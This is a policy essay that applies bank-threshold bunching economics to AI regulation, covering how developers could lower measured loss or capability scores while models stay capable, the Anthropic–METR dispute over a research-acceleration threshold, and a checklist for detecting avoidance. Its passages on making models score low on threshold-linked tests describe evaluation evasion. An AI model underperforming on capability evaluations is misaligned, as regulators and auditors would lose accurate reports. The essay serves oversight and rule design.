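|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Better for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 130, 133 and 140 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, which is more capable. The testing set-ups differed, so the scores are not perfectly comparable, but o3's 12-point lead is hard to dismiss. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and uses a great deal of reinforcement learning to train its own models, so it isn't a neutral judge of which stage to limit. Its preferred system would track the finished model's abilities, so it would also cover reinforcement learning.

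Kaplan's second objection is more directly about avoidance. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, a developer could change its training at almost no cost so that the loss figure got worse while the model stayed just as capable.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example using perplexity, another way of expressing loss. If a model assigns zero probability to the letter Z, its perplexity is infinite on any test text that contains a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler ones probably exist. It may also be unclear what counts as a trick, since a developer can have good reasons to train a model to do something other than predict the next word.

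Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit. They expect that people would notice the worst abuses and improve the standard over time. That hope is reasonable if outside auditors can read the training code and data and can train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, but much less so if developers report the number themselves.

### What the cost formula implies

In the bunching study's formula, a bank whose natural size is e^x times the line loses this share of its profit by shrinking to the line:

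1 − (1 + x)e^(−x)

An $11 billion bank gives up about 0.43% of its profit to get down to $10 billion. The formula assumes that the bank's business shrinks as much as its reported size. An AI developer may be able to lower the reported number while keeping most of the model's value. Let *f* be the share of the reduction that is real, on the same logarithmic scale. The loss becomes:

1 − (1 + fx)e^(−fx)

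For small reductions, the loss is roughly (fx)²/2. If only a tenth of the reduction is real, the loss is about a hundredth of what it would be if all of it were real. The table shows how far above the threshold a model could naturally be before its developer would rather accept the duty.

| Share of the reduction that is real | Duty costs 0.41% of profit | Duty costs 0.01% of profit |
|---|---|---|
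| All of it | 1.10 times the line | 1.01 times |
| Half | 1.20 times | 1.03 times |
| A tenth | 2.5 times | 1.15 times |
| None | No limit | No limit |

For a company that earns $1 billion a year, a duty costing 0.01% of profit amounts to $100,000, perhaps the price of preparing one short report. A bank would shrink by at most slightly more than 1% to escape such a light duty. But an AI developer that cared only about profit and could lower its measured capability for free would do so however far above the threshold it was.

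A lighter duty leads fewer banks to bunch just below the threshold, because most find that escaping it isn't worth shrinking. But if an AI developer can get a low capability score without giving anything up, it still gains by avoiding even a light duty. In that case, the rule-writer has to put developers at a disadvantage for misleadingly low scores, rather than rely on lightening the duty.

A penalty can deter cheating only if it is large enough, given the chance of detection, to outweigh the cost of complying. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a duty cost $5 million a year and a developer had a one in ten chance of being caught cheating, the expected cost of a single fine would be at most $100,000. Losing the trust of customers, employees and investors might cost the developer far more, but only if the cheating became known outside the company.

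### Which of the formula's assumptions fail

The formula treats profit as nearly flat around a bank's natural size. That assumption is doubtful for AI because customers can quickly switch to a better model. A developer that deliberately made its best model 10% weaker could lose much more than 0.43% of its profit. Developers are therefore probably less willing than banks to stay below a threshold by actually limiting what they build, which makes misleading measurement more tempting by comparison.

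The formula also assumes that a firm can choose its size, as a bank can by selling bonds in December to get below $10 billion. An AI developer can choose its compute in advance, but it learns what a model can do only after training, and sometimes well after. If the model turns out to be above a capability threshold, the developer can withhold it or try to remove the dangerous ability, but both are harder than selling bonds.

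Another assumption is that the duty costs every firm the same share of profit. One developer might only have to publish a document it had already written, while another might have to delay a launch for two months and lose customers to a competitor. The formula also uses a ratio, which is meaningful for the size of training runs but not for many capability scores. A score of 150, for example, does not mean 10% more capability than a score of 136.

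Timing also matters more for AI than for banks. A developer may need to stay below a threshold only until it has launched a product, and could then report the higher score and accept the duty. An annual count would miss such a delay.

A bank gains little from announcing that it has reached $10 billion in assets, but high test scores help an AI developer attract customers, staff and investors. This makes a capability threshold harder to avoid, because a developer that wants to look weak to a regulator and strong to the market has to give them conflicting accounts, which the regulator can compare.

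### Too few developers to count

The bunching study had only about 17 banks near $10 billion in assets at any time, and there are far fewer leading AI developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of risks inside AI companies with four participants: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Suppose each of these four developers trained one model close to a line, and that each model was equally likely to finish just above or just below if none of them were avoiding the line. All four would finish below by chance about 6% of the time, so even a unanimous result would miss the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. With five developers, four or more would finish below by chance about 19% of the time.

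Counting every model, not just one per developer, would enlarge the sample but add little information, because a company's models share methods, staff and budgets and so are not independent choices. AI models also have no equivalent of the smooth curve fitted to thousands of bank reports, because training methods change so fast that nobody knows how many models to expect at each level of compute or ability.

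### Evidence that could replace bunching

Outsiders can repeat a developer's tests even when there is only one developer to study. The tester takes the finished model, works hard to draw out its abilities and compares the results with the developer's own. Some difference is normal, because an outsider might spend more effort or use better tools. The tester therefore compares the gap on tests that trigger a duty with the gap on similar tests that don't.

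Suppose the outsider's scores average four points higher than the developer's on 20 ordinary tests and 25 points higher on three tests linked to a threshold. The four points are a reasonable estimate of the general difference in effort, which leaves 21 points to explain. The same reasoning applies to comparing banks near $10 billion, where duties began, with banks near $20 billion, where none did.

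An extra gap can still have an innocent cause. Many developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses will score badly on the tests linked to a threshold. The outsider therefore needs a version of the model that does not refuse, and permission to train it further.

Internal records can help show intent. A developer that planned a training run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 0.98 × 10^26 would have a plan, a stopping date and probably some messages about the reason. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work, recording the type of work, the user, the chips, the hours and the model. It argues that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but that additional checks could limit the error to about 6%. With an error that large and a threshold of 10^26, a regulator could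 not tell 0.97 × 10^26 from 1.03 × 10^26, so the duties may need to begin somewhat below the level that worries the rule-writer.

Timing is the other useful clue of avoidance. The strongest bank evidence was that New York Community Bancorp passed $50 billion in assets in the same quarter that Congress raised the threshold. If California raised its compute threshold to 3 × 10^26 and a developer's models promptly moved from just below the old threshold to just below the new one, that would be similarly strong evidence. A release shortly before a law takes effect, or a test shortly before the last round of training, would be weaker evidence because companies have other reasons for their schedules.

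The public launch date can be the wrong date to use, because a model can help build its successor for months before customers see it, and some models never reach customers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that outside reviewers of Anthropic found the date a model became available to most employees more informative.

### Anthropic's research threshold in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research provides the most detailed recent example of a developer measuring itself close to a threshold. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two.

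METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Both "less than two" and "roughly two" are accurate descriptions of that figure, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

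A factor of 1.97 is 1.5% below two, as $9.85 billion in assets is 1.5% below the $10 billion threshold. A bank of that size could tell from its accounts, with little doubt, which side of the threshold it was on. Research speed is measured much less precisely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered a slightly later period and found that scores on Anthropic's index had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

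On 10 November, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Either observed or expected acceleration can meet the threshold, and Anthropic based its decision on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The company was about to sell shares to the public at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A misleading statement to investors can lead to lawsuits, so a company has a reason to be careful in a securities filing that it may not have in an ordinary risk report.

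None of this shows that a developer deliberately kept a model or a score below a threshold. A company that wanted to stay under a factor of two might well write "not yet", but so might an honest company whose best estimate was slightly lower. Anthropic did declare the threshold met, which is the opposite of avoidance, although only after an outsider had questioned its earlier wording. The episode is better evidence that a threshold can fall within the measurement error, in which case whether the duties apply depends on who writes the summary.

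An earlier METR review shows how that can go wrong without any intent to mislead. Anthropic's February report used a staff survey to support its conclusion that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion, partly because of later evidence, but not with Anthropic's support for it. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

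METR's later access was much better. From August to October it saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and it interviewed researchers. But it did not test the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline its requests. Anthropic also removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. That may be true, but readers then have to rely on METR's judgement in a way that readers of a bank's quarterly report do not.

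Developers can also change a threshold they wrote themselves. Anthropic's August report used new, more detailed definitions of its risk thresholds. thezvi considered the new wording on research acceptable, but expected any leading developer whose model crossed a line in a seemingly harmless way to rewrite the line or find another way around it. Banks had to persuade Congress to raise the $50 billion threshold, which took eight years. A company can revise its own policy much faster, sometimes for good reasons, so the date of each change and the scores of the models then in training are worth recording.

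### A checklist for writing the rule

- **What is counted?** Choose something that is expensive to lower without lowering the risk. Compute is reasonable as a first filter, but the 2026 Claude models show that it can't be the only test. Combine it with capability tests so that passing any one line triggers the duties. If a developer has to pass every line, it can escape by staying below just one. For each capability test, specify the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of extra training, and require a version of the model without refusals.

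- **Who counts?** The developer can produce the first figure, but someone else should be able to repeat the measurement on the finished model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. A rule could require this near a threshold, and could let the evaluators publish their conclusion even when the company withholds the evidence.

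- **On what date?** A single yearly date invites the December dip seen with the debit fee cap. A four-quarter average followed by a year to comply would be far too slow for models that improve within months. Measure before training starts, when staff begin to use the model and before release, then test again when better methods appear. Let an expected crossing count, as the EU's law and Anthropic's policy do, so that safeguards are ready in time.

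- **Which affiliates and derived models are included?** Count companies under common control, and consider counting a partner that pays for the training or sells most of the access. Include models distilled from a covered model, as New York's 2025 bill did, and fine-tuned versions. Include models that a developer uses only internally, since a rule that begins at release gives it a reason to keep its strongest model in-house.

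- **How is the line revised?** Set a review at least once a year, because training methods change much faster than prices or GDP. Allow the compute line to fall as well as rise. When a line rises, examine each model that would be released from the duties. If the threshold is in a company's own policy, have it publish the old wording, the new wording and the reason, and don't let the change apply to a model that is already in testing.

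- **How would avoidance show?** Decide this before the rule takes effect, and collect a baseline. Keep the developer's training plans, compute logs and early test results. Compare outside scores with the developer's on tests that trigger duties and on tests that don't, and compare its risk reports with what it tells customers and investors. When a line moves, check whether the models just below it move too.
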